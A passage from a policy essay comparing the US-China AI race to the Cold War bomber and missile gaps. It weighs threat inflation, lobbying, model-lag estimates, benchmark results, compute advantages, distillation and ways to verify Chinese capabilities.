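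The thesis depends entirely on facts about China. History can make a misreading plausible, but it cannot show that one has occurred or how large it is. If officials believed the lead over China was three months and it was actually six, they would be wrong, but the lead would still be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

Avi Parrack reached a similar conclusion with a different argument at the end of October. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI. He thinks the United States could slow down because it would keep its main advantage, computing power. His argument therefore does not depend on American officials having exaggerated how good Chinese models are.

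### The argument, premise by premise

The references to the Cold War in this literature are mostly short, and they leave much of the reasoning unstated. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rival's real capabilities are hidden, so outsiders have to estimate them.
2. Estimators fill the holes in the evidence with the most dangerous possibility.
3. People who gain from a high estimate spread it and leave out the doubts.
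4. The response to the exaggerated threat is costly, and can be dangerous in itself.

The conclusion is that governments should want direct evidence about Chinese AI before they accept a Chinese lead, or the prospect of one, as a reason to develop AI faster.

Belfield and Ruhl argue that secrecy may be a worse problem with AI than with missiles, because software is harder to verify. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lure its rivals into pursuing capabilities that nobody has.

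Besides assuming the worst, analysts may fill gaps in their evidence by assuming that a rival thinks as they do. The Strategy Bridge quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that analysts of Soviet missiles often used "the American analogue" to settle unclear points, asking in effect what the United States would build in the Soviet Union's place. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) makes a similar charge about AI, that Americans have projected onto China their own ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. It notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, but this is fairly weak evidence because a government need not publish its most sensitive plans. Transformer also reports that China has made no concerted move to pool its computing power, which is stronger evidence.

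This kind of projection can also produce underestimates. In the 1950s, American analysts expected too many intercontinental bombers and too few medium ones. If China cares more about putting AI into factories than about building the most capable model, Americans who watch only the models could miss a Chinese lead elsewhere. Bauschard makes much the same point when he asks what a country is supposed to "lead" in.

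Transformer's account of lobbying is the fullest evidence that interested parties have promoted fear of Chinese AI:

- In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.
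- In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, head of the military contractor Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Companies have also used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight limits on selling advanced chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. This suggests that at least some of them chose the policy first and then cited China to support it. *Do We Have an AI Gap*, an opinion piece on a technology trade site, likewise compares talk of an AI gap to the missile gap, describing both as convenient arguments for larger budgets.

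A speaker's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but the claim can still be true. Transformer grants that some advocates of the race are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The Army was right when it disputed the bomber forecast in 1957, even though it had its own budget to think of. Both sides also have interests. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slower one, and Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

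The harm done by a false alarm is easier to see in the missile case than in AI. Bird and Bird report that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after the Soviet successes of 1957. Belfield and Ruhl add that this sprint brought about sooner the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. With AI, the main harm would be companies skipping safety work to stay ahead. Bauschard also cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. But that danger comes from an American lead and would exist even if Washington judged Chinese AI perfectly, so it is an argument against racing rather than evidence of threat inflation.

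Of those who apply the comparison to AI, only Shanahan names the bomber gap, and González quotes him. Belfield and Ruhl refer only to the missile gap, as do Mouton and Vagle's title. POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter on military spending, mentions both gaps, but in a complaint about exaggerating the Chinese military in general. Leaving out the bomber gap omits some of the most useful evidence. The missile estimate fell sharply between June and September 1961, once good photographs arrived, but the bomber forecast came down much more slowly, even after the agencies had good evidence on production.

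## Does the comparison fit what is known about Chinese AI?

Estimates from the last quarter of 2026 put the best Chinese AI models between three months and a year behind the best American ones. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the longest estimate, six months to a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The shortest estimate is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

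Clark and Wang gave overall judgements, while the 93 days were measured against one American model, which may not have been the best at the time. Clark's employer also has an interest in the answer, since a longer American lead leaves more time for the slowdown it proposes.

Some writers, including Alvin Graylin in the Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, put the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI at only two to three months. The events he mentions date his estimate to the spring of 2026. He supports it partly with figures on how many people use Chinese models, but usage depends on price as well as ability.

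### Why the estimates differ

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a−d)). A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit all the results, then checks how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. The answer depends heavily on which tasks are in the exam:

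| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Moving programs to a new language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

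The Chinese model nearly kept up on the mathematics and science tests, where every model scored at least 90 percent. It fell far behind on the harder tasks, including two sets that are not public, the ARC Prize Foundation's abstract puzzles and CAISI's own program-moving tasks. Developers can tune a model to a public test and choose which results to report. CAISI is part of a government that wants America to lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. CAISI's figure of eight months therefore deserves more trust than DeepSeek's figure of two months.

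Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. In the same month, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. But near the top of a scale, a difference of a few points can mean many more errors. On the science questions, DeepSeek's model scored only six points below GPT-5.5 but made two and a half times as many errors. Across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times those of DeepSeek's model.

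The newest scores are also hard to interpret, because the same model looks much closer to the leaders in October's figures than in December's. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points and ranked it fourth in the world (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company expected the model to cut the gap between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best closed models from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese column on the launch. By early December, EconoTimes gave Kimi's score as 46 to 47, some 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. New American models could widen the gap but could not lower Kimi's own score, so Artificial Analysis presumably changed the test.

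Release dates also affect the measured gap. A Chinese lab that releases a flagship model every six months will seem to fall steadily behind and then suddenly catch up, even if its research advances at a constant rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That record is probably a better guide to the gap than any single release.

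Even a correct estimate of the lag in months doesn't show how fast the leading models are improving. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart. If the pace of progress doubles, a country that stays four months behind is twice as far behind in ability.

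### The model and the fleet

A test score describes a country's best model, but not how many copies of it the country can run. That number depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the power to run them. In the bomber comparison, test scores correspond to the performance of one aircraft, and compute is closer to the size of the fleet.

Writing in Freedom Frequency, Wang puts the American advantage in compute at about seven to one, while Parrack puts it at nine to one. Parrack argues that a nine-to-one advantage would let the United States run about nine times as many AI workers as China, even if the two countries' models were equally good. A Chinese model that matched the best American one would therefore not give China equal AI power, just as one good bomber did not give the Soviet Union a large bomber force.

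More compute also speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held for whole countries, a seven-to-one advantage would make American research about 2.6 times as fast, and a nine-to-one advantage three times as fast. The disagreement between Wang and Parrack therefore matters less than it first appears.

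How each country divides its compute may matter more. By Parrack's figures, four Chinese labs of equal size that pooled their chips would have slightly more compute than one leading American lab. Americans who look only at national totals could therefore be too confident about the race to build the single best model. There is no sign yet of a concerted Chinese effort to pool chips, but a government could order one faster than it could build chip factories.

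Capability can't be judged from chip counts alone, because labs can also get similar results with less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, but argued that the American advantage in total compute mattered more. China's models did not catch up on Epoch AI's index. The American advantage in compute has lasted, and Wang thinks it is still growing.

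### A July headline and the Bison count

The reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is the closest recent parallel to the Bison count of April 1955. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. The model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). In that evaluator's broader text ranking, it beat the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

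David Sacks, an AI investor and White House adviser, cited the coding result when he warned that America was in danger of losing the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) connects the warning to his case for light regulation. Like the Air Force in 1955, Sacks drew a conclusion about a whole country from a small, favourable sample, which supported a policy he already wanted.

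Better evidence was available almost at once. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own published results had Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests. A company launching a model has no reason to understate it. On 23 July, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 attempts on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

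These tests covered only hacking, and the testers called them preliminary. Still, they gave some reason for concern, because Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. An opinion piece summarised in OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* had said the model probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. That was too reassuring, at least for small and poorly defended networks.

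The bomber forecast persisted for more than a year after good evidence about production was available, whereas outsiders had a direct test of Kimi K3 within a week. Axios also reported that American labs had stronger models on the way and that Moonshot might have relied on American technology. Its headline expressed much more certainty than the article, just as testimony about Soviet bombers expressed more certainty than the secret estimates.

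### When forecasts run low

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 came years before American intelligence expected it, which is a warning against overcorrecting for exaggerated estimates. In 1974, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American forecasts made after the missile gap had repeatedly understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. If he was right, American forecasts were still inaccurate after the bomber and missile gaps had been exposed as exaggerations.

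Chinese AI has also turned out to be more capable than people expected. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that days before Kimi K3 launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) reports that the model surprised many in Washington and Silicon Valley, who had thought China was much further behind. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* shortened its estimate of the lag from the much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

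These surprises were smaller than the one in 1949. SemiAnalysis was arguably right in the narrow sense, since Kimi K3 still fell short of the best American models. A lag of three to five months is near the low end of Epoch AI's historical range, so Kimi K3 was more an unusually good result for a Chinese lab than a break with the past.

Opinion then turned pessimistic. For two months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models, and according to 佘, people began to ask whether Chinese AI was finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in late October, just as Chinese media were reporting Clark's remark that Chinese models were "too stupid" to form runaway swarms of agents. Forecasters who followed prevailing opinion would have overestimated Chinese AI in July and underestimated it in September.

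### What bombers cannot teach about AI

Chinese AI depends partly on American AI, whereas Soviet factories could keep building Bisons without American ones. This dependence comes especially through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a speaker named McGuire explains that a company can query a rival's model millions of times and avoid much of the cost of training. He adds that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from text on the internet.

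Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own designs. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro supports this claim, because it improved on K3 after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. But Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the newer model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The base would keep whatever it had already learned from American models, so the improvement is weak evidence that Moonshot did not use them.

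This dependence matters for the pacing debate. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese labs rely heavily on American models, they would have less to copy and might slow down too, but if their progress is mostly home-grown, they would keep going and the gap would close. The current lag is consistent with either case. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If that happened, it would be some evidence of dependence.

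If AI speeds up AI research, as Thiessen and Brose argue, a small lead may also grow in a way that a lead in bombers could not. On present evidence this favours the United States, which has more compute to run AI systems that do research. But Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal the trained models or the methods behind them. Because a spy could copy a frontier model, the fear that China might catch up very suddenly is more reasonable than the same fear was about Soviet bombers, which could not be copied that way.

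### What could do the U-2's work?

Model testing comes closest, and open weights make it much easier. Anyone with enough hardware can download the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* and check what the model can do. The equivalent in 1955 would have been the Soviet Union letting Americans inspect and fly a Bison bomber. Independent testing can also confirm a company's claims. Moonshot reported 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, and Artificial Analysis got 67.2 percent, according to EconoTimes.

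But a lab's public models may understate its abilities. Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a tester who found the released model poor at hacking would have learned little about what Moonshot can build. Labs in both America and China may also keep their best models private, and CAISI's comparison covers only public releases.

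Military use of AI is even harder to observe, and it may not reflect which country has the most advanced models. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old because newer ones took so long to approve. If Chinese forces can approve models faster, as he believes, they could have better AI in service even while Chinese labs trail American ones.

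Investigators could estimate how much compute China has by adding up the chips that Chinese factories produce and foreign companies sell to China, then subtracting those that fail or wear out. The total would miss smuggled chips, and Axios describes the smuggling networks as extensive. Official sales figures can be especially misleading. In the spring, Graylin reported that apparently none of Nvidia's H200 chips had been sold to China, but that did not mean Chinese labs had no restricted chips. A national total also would not show whether the chips were at one lab or twenty.

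Analysts can separately check estimates of computing capacity against electricity use, since a large data centre is hard to hide and needs a lot of power. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. If those were less efficient Chinese chips, the same power would yield less computing. An analyst who assumed they were the newest Nvidia chips would therefore overestimate the site's capacity, much as analysts in 1955 overestimated the output of Soviet factories by assuming production would rise quickly.

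National electricity figures would be almost useless for gauging China's AI capabilities. By Wang's figures in Freedom Frequency, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States, but it is still short of chips. Analysts would have to watch individual data centres, and even then they could not easily tell whether a data centre was training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a Chinese lab rented its chips abroad, the power would come from another country's grid.
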